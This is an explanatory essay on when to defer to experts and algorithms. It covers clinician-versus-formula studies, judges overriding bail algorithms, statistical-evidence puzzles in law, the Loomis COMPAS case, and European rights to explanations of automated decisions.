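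The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied experts' long-range political forecasts for fifteen years and found that they were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein blame the environment, since large historical developments are too complex to foresee. They ask what the 20th century would have been like if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. Later forecasting tournaments showed that some people forecast nearer events well, so Tetlock's finding applies to long-range forecasts and not to political judgement in general.

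Share prices are also very hard to predict from public information, so even an excellent record may mean little. Among 1,000 fund managers who each have a 50% chance of beating the market in any year, about one will beat it ten years in a row by luck. An investor who hears only about that manager will think premise 1 is well supported.

A record can also mislead when the expert influences the results. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, then went on to the next patient without washing his hands. His predictions came true because he was spreading the disease. His success rate would have been high, and he would have received plenty of misleading feedback.

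Many experts are reliable at only part of their job. Auditors may be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. A financial analyst may know whether a company will do well without knowing whether its shares are too cheap. Premise 2 often fails this way for human experts, because a client sees a single profession, though it involves several tasks with different success rates.

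### Why confidence is a poor substitute

When people have no record of an expert's accuracy, they tend to go by how sure the expert seems. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt he knew each candidate and could foresee how well they would do. Reports from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt just as certain about the next candidate. He called this the illusion of validity.

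The feeling of confidence is misleading because it depends much more on whether the information fits together than on whether it is reliable. Three glowing references make an employer confident, even if the referees are all repeating the same rumour. Wrong intuitions also feel much like right ones. If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, the ball costs 5 cents, but most people immediately think it costs 10. About half the students tested at top American universities gave the wrong answer, as did up to 90% at somewhat less selective ones, although a few seconds of checking would have exposed the mistake.

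Kahneman and Klein think experts are better at noticing that a situation is unusual than at telling whether their own hunch comes from skill. Some doctors are good at recognising that a case fits no familiar pattern, and structural engineers will often send a client to a colleague who knows the material better. A patient should therefore take it seriously when a doctor says a case is strange, but give less weight to the doctor saying "I'm certain".

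### Replacing one's own reasons or weighing them

Suppose a patient has good grounds for trusting her doctor but also has her own ideas about her illness. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski argued in 2012 that if the doctor is an authority for the patient, the doctor's belief should replace the patient's own reasons rather than be added to them as one more piece of evidence.

The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of Zagzebski's *Epistemic Authority* explains that, on this view, the patient's reason to believe the doctor does not depend on what the doctor believes, so the patient would have had the same reason to accept the opposite diagnosis if the doctor had reached it. Her deference is justified by her own conscientious judgement that she is more likely to form a belief that survives careful reflection by believing the doctor than by working it out herself. Zagzebski thinks that even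 thermometers and satellite navigation systems can be authorities in this sense.

Zagzebski took the idea from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who used it to explain practical authority, such as a government's. For Raz, the point of an authority is to help people do better at what they have reason to do than they could on their own. They lose that benefit if they follow the authority only when they already agree with it.

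Suppose a doctor answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and a patient 70%, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 34 questions in 100, and the doctor is right on 27 of those. If the patient always accepts the doctor's answer, the patient is right 90% of the time. If the patient instead sides with herself in a random half of the disagreements, she is right 80% of the time.

The argument assumes that she has no other information to help her choose. Suppose she can pick out four disagreements in which she has an unusually good reason for her own view, and she is right in three of them. If she overrides the doctor in those four and defers in the rest, her success rate rises to 92%. Raz's argument is therefore strong when premise 3 holds, but it doesn't show that premise 3 always holds.

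Replacing one's own reasons with an expert's judgement also prevents double counting. If a patient has told her doctor about her cough, the doctor has already considered it, so the patient shouldn't count it again as evidence for or against the diagnosis. But this applies only to reasons the doctor knows about. If the patient forgot to mention a drug she takes, the doctor hasn't taken it into account.

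Christoph Jäger objects in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) that replacement has bad results, especially when the authority and the other person already agree. Suppose a student has correctly proved a theorem and then learns that her lecturer believes it too. On Zagzebski's view, she should now believe it because the lecturer does and no longer because of the proof. That seems to leave her worse off, since the proof let her understand why the theorem is true.

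Jennifer Lackey, who discusses the dispute in *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* (2016), thinks we should treat experts as advisers and weigh their opinions with all our other evidence. On a question about heart valves, a cardiologist's opinion may still outweigh almost anything a patient could think of. An adviser can also be useful without being right about the main question. In *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018), Lackey discusses fields in which experts disagree so widely that they may not know the answers. They can still know the arguments and the evidence, and pass these on.

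### An expert who says something absurd

The two views seem to imply different responses when a doctor with an excellent record tells a patient to take 60 painkillers before bed. The patient knows that an overdose can kill and that people sometimes misspeak. If she weighs her reasons, she will conclude that the doctor probably meant 60 milligrams and ask before taking anything.

If the doctor's statement replaces all her reasons, however, her knowledge about overdoses no longer counts, and she has as much reason to believe "60 tablets" as "two tablets". Lackey objects that someone who has given up her own reasons has no way to recognise when an authority says something outrageous.

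A defender of replacement has two replies. The first is that, on Zagzebski's account, the patient must judge that she does better by following the doctor, and she can withdraw that judgement when she hears "60 tablets". The second is that the words may not express the doctor's medical opinion, just as Deep Blue's random rook move did not come from its search. Both replies give the sensible result, but the patient can use them only because she knows something about painkillers. Her own reasons therefore still help to decide whether she should defer, and replacement becomes a rule for cases in which nothing has alarmed her.

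Weighing reasons goes wrong in other cases. A few of the signs the neonatal nurses relied on were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A doctor who had treated only adults might find a nurse's warning absurd, weigh it against long experience and leave a sick baby untreated. The doctor's experience with adults does not carry over to newborns, whereas the patient's knowledge about overdoses applies to her own case. To weigh reasons well, people have to know how good those reasons are, and Kahneman and Klein's findings about confidence suggest that they often don't.

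An ideal reasoner would probably weigh an expert's judgement against other evidence rather than let it replace their own reasoning. Most people may still make fewer mistakes if they habitually defer unless something is extremely odd. *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) addresses the related question of what people owe to those who know more than they do, if they shouldn't replace their own reasoning with the expert's. How much freedom people should have to make exceptions depends partly on how often those exceptions turn out to be right. Psychologists have studied this for decades by comparing experts with simple formulas.

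### Clinicians against formulas

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which clinicians and statistical formulas had predicted the same outcomes, such as whether a patient would recover. The formulas did at least as well in almost every study. Grove and Meehl summarise a much larger comparison in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996). Grove and four colleagues published that comparison in full in 2000.

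Grove and Meehl's review covered 136 studies of health and human behaviour, with predictions about outcomes such as diagnoses, parole violations and success in training. In every study, people and a mechanical procedure made predictions about the same cases. Grove and Meehl counted a study as a win for the people or the procedure only if the gap in accuracy was at least as large as that between 50% and 60% correct.

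By this standard, the formula was more accurate in 64 studies, the clinicians were more accurate in 8, and the two were roughly equal in 64. Kahneman and Klein, citing the full report, give the figures as 63, 8 and 65. The eight studies that favored clinicians had no obvious feature in common, so they don't point to a field in which clinicians do better. The clinicians' experience and training made little difference to the results.

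The clinicians always had at least as much information as the formula, and usually more. In a 1943 study, counsellors predicted the grades of new college students. They interviewed each student and saw test scores, school results, personality and interest questionnaires and an eight-page form. The formula used only an aptitude score and school grades, but it was about as accurate as the counsellors in predicting women's grades and more accurate in predicting men's.

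Inconsistency explains much of the difference in accuracy between experts and formulas. In a study published in 1970, Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to classify 861 patients as psychotic or neurotic from their scores on 11 scales of a personality test. For each clinician, he worked out a formula that imitated how that clinician weighed the scales. On new cases, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated. It applied the same weights every time, whereas clinicians may judge the same patient differently on different days.

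These results support premise 1 for formulas more than they undermine it for experts in general. Kahneman and Klein point out that most of the tasks had only weak cues, which people find hard to detect and to use consistently. The formulas were often wrong too, though less often than the experts. A formula also needs a clear outcome to predict, a body of similar past cases and fairly stable conditions, and a commander in a burning building may have none of these.

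### Meehl's broken leg

Meehl himself described the best-known case for overriding a formula. A sociologist's equation gives Professor X an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night. The sociologist then learns that the professor broke a leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast. Nobody should still believe the 84% estimate. Premise 3 fails because the equation leaves out a fact that changes the odds.

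Designers leave such facts out of formulas because each one is rare, but the chance that at least one applies can be much higher. If there are 50 such facts, and each has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of applying to a given person, at least one will apply to about 5% of people. Defenders of formulas therefore can't dismiss exceptions as too unusual to matter.

Exceptions help only if enough of them are right. For yes-or-no predictions, either the formula or the person who overrides it must be right, so

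accuracy with overrides = accuracy of the formula + d(2q − 1)

where d is the share of all cases in which the person overrides the formula, and q is the share of those overrides that are right. If the formula is right 80% of the time and a clinician overrides it in 20 cases out of 100, the clinician needs to be right in more than ten of them to improve on it. With eight right and twelve wrong, accuracy falls to 76%.

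Grove and Meehl use this reasoning in reverse. Clinicians and the formula are equally accurate where they agree, so if clinicians are less accurate overall, they must be wrong in most of the cases where the two disagree. This holds only for the studies in which the formula was more accurate. In the studies that found no difference, the clinicians must have been right in roughly half of the disagreements.

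Many disagreements also have nothing to do with broken legs. Clinicians often disagree with a formula simply because they give the same facts different weights, or weigh them inconsistently. Suppose that four of the 20 overrides are true broken-leg cases, in which the clinician is always right, and that 16 come from inconsistent weighing, in which the clinician is right four times. The results then depend on which overrides the clinic allows:

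| Overrides allowed | Right | Wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 80% |
| Broken-leg cases only | 4 | 0 | 84% |
| All 20 | 8 | 12 | 76% |
| Inconsistent weighing only | 4 | 12 | 72% |

A rule with no exceptions does better than one that lets clinicians override it whenever they disagree, even though some of their overrides are excellent. The best policy allows overrides only in broken-leg cases, but it works only if clinicians can identify those cases. The last row describes a risk that Grove and Meehl mention. A clinic that discourages deliberate exceptions but still lets clinicians form their own judgements may lose the good overrides and keep the bad ones.

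Grove and Meehl advise clinicians to set a high threshold for overriding a formula. The broken leg meets it because anyone can see the cast, and everyone agrees that people in hip casts don't go to the cinema. A parole board that overrides a formula because a prisoner seemed sorry has much weaker grounds, since it may have misread the prisoner and may not know how strongly remorse predicts behaviour after release.

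People also tend to overestimate how well their exceptions work. They remember when overriding the formula would have prevented a mistake, but overlook when it would have caused one. In 1996, Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated deliberate broken-leg exceptions from other disagreements with the formula.

### Judges and doctors who override

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city who saw an algorithm's recommendation and could reject it. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* dates the data to between October 2016 and March 2020. The algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ended, and recommended release or detention. The judges also saw information that the algorithm did not use.

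A judge might override the algorithm because the judge generally prefers to release more people, even if they both agree about who is dangerous. To separate this preference from disagreement about risk, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 70 of 100 defendants, the researchers asked what would have happened if the 70 with the lowest risk scores had been released instead. If 14 of the judge's 70 missed court or were arrested, but only 12 of the algorithm's 70 would have, the judge had chosen worse than the algorithm.

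Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done after release. But the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so lenient and strict judges dealt with similar defendants. Angelova and colleagues looked at how misconduct changed as judges released more of the people below a given risk score, then extrapolated to estimate the misconduct rate if all of those people had been released. They got similar results with several extrapolation methods and definitions of misconduct.

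On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done no worse by overriding at random. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, notes that the study covered only 62 judges, so the 10% who did better were about six people.

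The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They differed in how they used the additional information. The worse judges gave too much weight to weak signs, such as an address in another state, and too little to stronger ones, such as a warning from court staff that the defendant might be a threat to the community. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, the worse judges detained more low-risk defendants in other cases, with no detectable improvement in results.

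In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the worse ones put more weight on demographic factors such as race. This fits Grove and Meehl's suggestion that a few good exceptions can go unnoticed among many bad ones, but here the good exceptions came mainly from a few people.

An outsider would have had trouble using ordinary signs of expertise to tell in advance which judges' overrides deserved trust. The better judges resembled the others in demographics, political affiliation and years of experience, although they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

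The feedback judges receive may help explain why so few learned to do better. Judges may hear about it when they release a dangerous person, but they never find out that someone they detained was harmless, because that person had no chance to behave well. Kahneman and Klein's requirement of clear feedback is therefore only half met. They also cite an earlier review that lists court judges among the professions in which experienced people performed poorly.

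Angelova and colleagues report mixed findings about doctors. One study found that most departures from guidelines for atrial fibrillation, a disorder of the heart's rhythm, had no measurable justification, and that many doctors' decisions were no better than random. Another found that doctors and their close relatives follow guidelines on medication less often than other patients do. This could mean that doctors know when a guideline doesn't fit, or that they are overconfident about their own families.

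People may catch some of an algorithm's worst mistakes. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites research in which experts were more likely to override a risk score when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. But it also cites an experiment in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate. Kahneman and Klein agree that people should supervise algorithms, but warn that people become more passive when a machine is in charge.

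### When an exception is right

An override is most likely to be right when the formula lacked a decisive fact or had the wrong facts. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) gives errors in the data and unusual features of a case as reasons to let people override an algorithm. If a risk score counts five earlier convictions that belong to another person with the same name, the judge should disregard the score.

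The case for overriding a formula is much weaker when the judge has the same facts and only interprets them differently. The judge then needs evidence that they weigh those facts better than the formula does, and most people don't.

One way to judge an expert's overrides is to record them separately from the expert's general record, which may consist mostly of easy cases. This separate record has to be fairly long to distinguish skill from luck. If each override has a 50% chance of being right, at least 12 out of 20 will be right about 25% of the time, but at least 120 out of 200 will be right only about 0.3% of the time.

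Whether to override also depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. Suppose a formula puts a baby at low risk of infection, but a nurse thinks the baby looks ill and wants a blood test. If wrongly following the formula does harm F and wrongly overriding it does harm W, the nurse should override when the probability that she is right exceeds W/(F + W). If missing an infection is 19 times as bad as doing an unnecessary test, that threshold is 5%, so she should order the test if her chance of being right is above 5%, even if the formula is probably right.

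## Statistical evidence in legal decisions about individuals

A court that hears a claim for damages can mistakenly order a blameless defendant to pay or send a wronged claimant away with nothing. If these mistakes are equally bad, the rule for the nurse's blood test gives a threshold of 50%, which matches how lawyers usually describe the civil standard of proof, "more probable than not". But in some cases most people think that the claimant should lose even though the claim is clearly more likely true than false. These cases seem to conflict with Premise 4, that one may act on a decision that is probably good, because it would allow the court to find for the claimant.

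### Gatecrashers and buses

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen described one such case in 1977. A rodeo has 1,000 spectators, but only 499 paid. The organisers issued no tickets, and nobody saw who climbed the fence. They pick one spectator and sue for the price of admission. The probability that this person didn't pay is 50.1%, so the organisers should win. They could then win the same case against all 1,000 spectators, including the 499 who paid.

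A high probability that a defendant is liable may not make a verdict against them seem right. *Merely Statistical Evidence and the Principle of Indifference* describes a version of the Blue Bus case in which a bus hits a pedestrian on a route with 100 buses, 80 run by the Blue Bus company and 20 by the Red Bus company. The only eyewitness could not tell whose bus it was. The probability that Blue Bus is liable seems to be 80%, but people tend to say that this isn't enough to hold the company liable.

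The 80% figure assumes that every bus was equally likely to be the one that crashed. If each Red bus crashed four times as often as each Blue one, the probability would be only 50%. This is an objection to premise 2, but evidence that the two companies have similar accident rates would answer it. Even with that evidence, most people would probably be reluctant to hold Blue Bus liable.

Massachusetts' highest court rejected a similar claim in 1945. Betty Smith had swerved to avoid a bus on a street where only one company, Rapid Transit, had a licence to run a bus line. The court held that it was not enough for the odds to favour her somewhat. A higher standard of proof does not remove the problem. Suppose 99 of 100 prisoners in a yard attack a guard, and nobody can tell which one did not. Each prisoner is 99% likely to be guilty, but few people would convict one on that basis alone.

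### A witness who is no more reliable

Courts readily accept evidence that seems no stronger. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) describes a hypothetical eyewitness who recognises the bus as a Blue Bus but is right only about 70% of the time in such cases. Courts would readily base a verdict on her testimony, although 70% is less than 80%.

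The comparison is not quite fair, because the probability that the witness is right when she says the bus was blue depends on how common blue buses are. If half the buses are blue, it is 70%. If 80% are blue, it is about 90% (0.8 × 0.7 out of 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3). But this dependence makes the puzzle worse when she says the bus was red. If 80% of the buses are blue, she would wrongly say "red" after 24% of accidents and rightly say it after 14%, so there would still be a 63% probability that the bus was blue. A court that heard only her testimony might well hold Red Bus liable, and it would probably be wrong.

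### Evidence that the event helped to cause

*Liability and Individualized Evidence* (Thomson, 1986) discusses a driver, Mrs. Smith, who swerves to avoid a weaving taxi and breaks both legs. The town has two taxi companies, Red Cab and Green Cab, and she knows only that the other car was a taxi. In a version from MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, Red Cab owns 60% of the taxis.

Thomson thinks Mrs. Smith lacks individualised evidence, which must have a suitable causal connection with the fact in dispute. If a witness says that the taxi was red, its colour probably helped cause her to say so. The evidence can also be a cause of the disputed fact, as when a motive leads to a crime. Red Cab's share of the town's taxis did not result from the accident, and would have been the same if a green taxi had caused the accident. A jury that relied on this share and reached the right verdict would have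 been lucky.

This account applies naturally to DNA evidence. A laboratory may use statistics to calculate how rare a DNA profile is, but if the defendant left the sample, the defendant's presence caused the match. It also helps with mixed cases. In 1980 a Michigan appeals court ruled against the rental company Hertz over damage done by a yellow truck with a Hertz logo, on evidence that Hertz owned 90% of such trucks. Someone had seen the logo, so part of the evidence came from the truck itself.

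It is harder to say which causal connections are suitable. A company that puts more taxis on the road will cause more accidents, so its share of the taxis has some causal relevance. If a witness says the taxi was red when it was green, its redness cannot have caused her testimony, and the court doesn't know whether she is mistaken. The MIT notes therefore require only that a causal connection be plausible. Even with a causal connection, a witness who is right just 55% of the time is no better a guide than a statistic of 80%. Thomson has identified a difference between the two kinds of evidence, but a court that mainly wants to avoid mistakes needs a further reason to care about it.

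### Evidence that would have been different

Enoch and colleagues explain the difference between eyewitness and statistical evidence by sensitivity. Evidence for a claim is sensitive if it would probably have been different had the claim been false. If the bus had been red, the eyewitness would probably not have said "blue", but Blue Bus would still have owned 80 of the 100 buses.

The same pattern appears outside the law. Someone who holds one of a million lottery tickets is almost certain to lose, but most people would not say the holder knows the ticket has lost before hearing the result. They would say the holder knows this after reading the winning number in a newspaper, even if newspapers misprint more than one number in a million. If the ticket had won, the newspaper would probably have printed a different number, but the odds would have been the same.

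However, even good testimony can fail to be sensitive. Suppose a reliable witness honestly reports seeing a man commit a burglary, but an enemy of his had planned to bribe her to accuse him if he stayed at home. Her testimony is not sensitive, because she would have said the same thing if he had been innocent. Michael Pardo prefers a different condition, safety, which requires that a belief could not easily have been false. A belief based on her testimony meets this condition if the bribe was a remote possibility, but a belief based on the word of a witness who errs 30% of the time could easily have been false too. Enoch and Spectre (2019), in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*, defend their account against Pardo and doubt that safety has much value here.

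They also doubt that such ideas should determine legal policy. *Sense and "Sensitivity"* (Enoch and Fisher, 2015) distinguishes epistemic from instrumental approaches. The main instrumental argument concerns incentives. Suppose admission to the rodeo costs $10 and a spectator who loses in court pays $50. If the court relies on the statistic and holds everyone liable, gatecrashers pay $50 and honest spectators pay $60, including admission. If it relies instead on an usher who classifies each spectator correctly 70% of the time, gatecrashers can expect to pay $35 and honest spectators $25. Only relying on the usher makes it cheaper to be honest, because the usher's testimony depends on what each spectator did.

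The incentive argument works well for the rodeo but badly for the buses. If Blue Bus had to pay for every accident in which nobody identified the bus, it would save money by preventing its own accidents. Red Bus would have no such incentive, but neither company would have one if the court dismissed all such claims.

### Errors that call for an explanation

The philosopher Martin Smith says that evidence gives a claim normic support if it would take more explanation for the evidence to be true and the claim false than for both to be true. If an eyewitness says that the bus was blue but it was red, there must be an explanation, such as poor light or a lie. If the only evidence was that 80% of the buses were blue, there is nothing to explain, because the other 20% were red. Smith thinks that a conviction requires normic support, and that a bare statistic cannot provide it, however high the probability.

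Smith accepts the surprising conclusion that a "cold hit", in which the police find a suspect only by searching a DNA database, lacks normic support on its own, because two people can share a profile by coincidence and this needs no special explanation. In *Proof Paradoxes and Normic Support*, Di Bello argues that if this is correct, virtually no other trial evidence has normic support either. For example, a witness may pick the wrong person because two people happen to look alike, without being careless or dishonest.

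Even someone who cares only about probabilities has some reason to be cautious about cold hits. Suppose one person in a billion has the DNA profile and 60 million people could have left the sample. We should expect about 0.06 innocent matches, so the probability that the suspect left the sample is about 94% (1/1.06), which may be too low for a conviction.

Smith's test also becomes less clear as a witness becomes less reliable. When a witness who is right 99% of the time makes a mistake, we naturally ask what went wrong. A mistake by a witness who is wrong three times in ten is more like the arrival of a red bus, which needs no special explanation.

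### The case for following the probabilities

If these accounts only describe our reluctance, the reluctance may be mistaken. Suppose there are 100 accidents like the one in the Blue Bus case, and Blue Bus caused 80 of them. A court that always holds Blue Bus liable makes 20 mistakes, while a court that always dismisses the claim makes 80, leaving 80 people without the compensation Blue Bus owes them. In the rodeo case the difference is tiny, with 499 mistakes if the court holds every spectator liable and 501 if it holds none of them liable.

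*Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*, a later paper by Enoch and colleagues, accuses some philosophers of "knowledge fetishism". If one legal system convicts an innocent person in 1% of trials, and another does so in 2% but all its correct verdicts amount to knowledge, an innocent defendant would prefer the first. Enoch and colleagues therefore think that sensitivity may explain the intuition about statistical evidence without justifying a rule against such evidence. *Statistical Evidence* (2022), a law review article, agrees that epistemic reasons other than accuracy do not straightforwardly support such a rule.

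The first of two good replies is that a claimant who offers only a statistic may be hiding something. Mrs. Smith could have asked both companies for their drivers' schedules. If she didn't, or if she did and won't show them to the court, the probability that Red Cab was responsible is lower, and premise 3 fails. But this explains only part of people's reluctance, because they remain reluctant when told that no other evidence exists.

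The other reply is about who bears the mistakes. If the court always follows the majority, Blue Bus pays for all 100 accidents and Red Bus for none. With an eyewitness, the errors fall on both companies. A court could avoid this unfairness by making Blue Bus pay 80% of each claim and Red Bus 20%, so that each pays about what it owes in total. California's Supreme Court adopted a similar solution in 1980 for the drug DES, because many people harmed by the drug before birth could not find out which company had made the pills. Damages can be divided this way, but a criminal court must either convict a prisoner or acquit him, even if the probability of guilt is 99%.

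The case for following the probabilities is therefore strong when the defendants are companies, the stakes are financial and no better evidence exists. It is weaker in criminal trials, where a rule of convicting on statistics would remove much of the reason to obey the law, because someone like the prisoner who held back would be convicted anyway.

### When a system's output resembles testimony

The argument from reliability is closer to eyewitness testimony than to the bus statistic. It infers something about one case from a success rate, but so does relying on the eyewitness's 70%. Her testimony differs from the bus statistic because what she says depends on the bus. Similarly, Stockfish chose 25.a4 because of where the pieces stood, and it would have chosen another move in a different position. Someone who says that the engine chose the move is therefore citing testimony together with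 the witness's record.

Two systems can be equally accurate even if only one responds to facts about the individual. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 loan applicants will repay. One system predicts that everyone will repay, and is right 90% of the time. Another examines each applicant's accounts and correctly classifies 90% of those who will repay and 90% of those who won't, so it is also right 90% of the time. Like the bus statistic, the first system's prediction about a particular applicant rests only on a proportion within a group. On Thomson's account and the sensitivity account, only the second system's output could count as evidence about that applicant.

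The second system's refusals are still not reliable, even though it looks at the applicant's own accounts. It predicts default for 90 of the 100 people who would default, but also for 90 of the 900 who would repay, so half the applicants it rejects would have repaid. A bank that cites the system's 90% accuracy to defend a rejection is therefore using the wrong rate. Another equally accurate system might also have accepted the same person.

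Many systems fall between a bare statistic and a witness. A risk score for criminal defendants may depend on age, earlier arrests and interview answers, but everyone with the same details gets the same score. Suppose that 60% of the people with a certain score commit another crime. The score helps distinguish this group from one in which 20% do, but it can't identify which people within the group will reoffend. If a particular defendant with that score committed no further crime, nobody would need a special explanation.

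Predictions also differ from the bus case because the event has not happened yet, so it can't have caused any evidence. A judge who thinks a defendant will reoffend has to rely on causes and signs of future behaviour, such as an addiction, and on how other people who had them usually behaved. Any objection to risk scores because they use data about other people therefore also applies to much of what judges do without them.

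### Eric Loomis's risk score

A court considered this objection in the case of Eric Loomis, whom prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, accused of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a program made by Northpointe. COMPAS uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to score three kinds of risk from one to ten. Loomis scored high on all three.

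According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), COMPAS compares a defendant with a group of similar people and does not predict the likelihood that the individual will reoffend. The report containing Loomis's scores warned that they were not meant for deciding the severity of a sentence or whether someone should go to prison. The judge nevertheless mentioned the scores, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history on supervision, when he ruled out probation. He imposed two consecutive sentences totaling six years in prison and five years of supervision.

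Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process. Northpointe kept its method secret, so he could not check whether the score was accurate. He also invoked his right to an individualised sentence and objected that COMPAS took his gender into account. An expert witness, David Thompson, added that the judge did not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California, a point that challenges premise 2 specifically.

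The Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It ruled that judges may consider COMPAS scores within certain limits, and that the score had not been decisive for Loomis because other, independent factors supported the judge's conclusion. *Wisconsin Supreme Court allows offender risk test that considers gender* (MPR News, 2016) reports that judges may not use the score to determine a sentence's severity, and should explain that it is only one of many factors. *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing* (Today's General Counsel) says that judges may use the scores to decide who is eligible for programmes outside prison and to set the terms of probation.

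The court also required officials to attach warnings to the scores, telling judges that the method is secret, that nobody had validated it on people in Wisconsin, and that some studies have raised the question of whether it disproportionately classifies black offenders as high-risk. ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016) notes that the ruling cited the outlet's investigation of COMPAS. These warnings give a judge good reasons to doubt the score, but they don't indicate how much to discount it. A judge who reads that nobody has validated COMPAS in Wisconsin can't tell whether a high score there means a 70% or a 40% risk.

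The requirement of independent support is sensible, but it may have had little effect in this case. The trial judge said he had used COMPAS to corroborate his findings and would have imposed the same sentence without it. But COMPAS draws on the defendant's criminal file, which the judge had also considered. If the COMPAS assessment and the judge's findings rest largely on the same past offences, their agreement provides little additional evidence, and a judge who treats it as confirmation counts those offences twice.

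Shirley Abrahamson, a justice of the Wisconsin Supreme Court, agreed with the ruling but wrote separately that a judge who considers such a tool must give a meaningful explanation of their reasoning on the record. An appeals court could then at least see whether the judge had relied on anything besides the score.

### The right to an explanation in European law

European law gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions about them. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit standing insufficient. She asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached this result, but the information it gave her showed a very good credit standing.

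The case concerned the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary of the ruling (C-203/22), explains that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how. Sending her an algorithm is not enough. Inside Privacy's *CJEU Clarifies GDPR Rights on Automated Decision Making and Trade Secrets* adds that a detailed description of every step is not enough either, because the explanation must be concise and intelligible.

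The court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the result. A lender might tell an applicant, for example, that it would have approved her if her income had been €200 higher. A general success rate does not provide this information, so a company could hardly satisfy the ruling by reporting that its scores are right 95% of the time. The lender's explanation shows that the income it recorded for the applicant affected her score, and it lets her correct that figure if it is wrong, but it does not show that people with her income are bad risks.

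A company must show any information it claims is a trade secret to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests of both sides and decides how much the person may see. In Wisconsin, Northpointe could refuse disclosure just by citing trade secrets.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a second right, which also covers decisions that people make with the help of an AI system. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, people can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of a decision if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers most kinds of high-risk system listed in an annex to the Act, including those used in the administration of justice, so a European defendant in Loomis's position could probably ask what part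 the score had played. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, and AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, interprets this to mean that the GDPR takes precedence.

Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) explains that amendments adopted that summer postponed the Act's rules on classifying high-risk systems, and most of the related duties, to 2 December 2027 for the systems in this annex. Article 86 is in another chapter, which kept its original date. But the amending law, published in July 2026, also exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the postponed rules take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. Read literally, this exempts every system now in use, so few people may be able to rely on Article 86 before December 2027. Systems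 intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

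## Justifying a policy of deference and justifying one act under it

A bank that follows its credit-scoring system on every application may make fewer mistakes than one whose staff decide for themselves. A customer whom the system wrongly refuses could accept this and still think the bank should have lent her the money. If the bank replies that it followed the best policy, it relies on a common defence of premise 4: an act is justified if it falls under a justified policy. Philosophers examined that step closely in the 1950s, mostly by asking why people should keep promises and obey other moral rules.

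### Rules that define a practice and rules that summarise experience

In *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955), Rawls separated the justification of a practice from the justification of an act within it. In his example, a boy asks his father why J is in jail, and the father answers that J robbed a bank and a court found him guilty. If the boy asks why people put each other in jail at all, the father talks about protecting society. Rawls assigns the first question to the judge, who considers what J did, and the second to the legislator, who considers what the institution will achieve.

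Rawls used the distinction to defend utilitarianism, which judges right and wrong by consequences. Critics said utilitarianism would let officials frame an innocent man whenever this would deter enough crime. Rawls asks us to imagine the institution that would give officials this power, which he calls "telishment". Nobody could easily check the officials, and citizens would never know whether a convict was guilty or whether they might be framed next. The institution would almost certainly not be useful, even though a single frame-up might look useful.

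He treats promises the same way. People who make promises give up the freedom to decide later on the merits so that others can plan. Someone who breaks a promise and explains only that breaking it was best on the whole has not understood what promising is.

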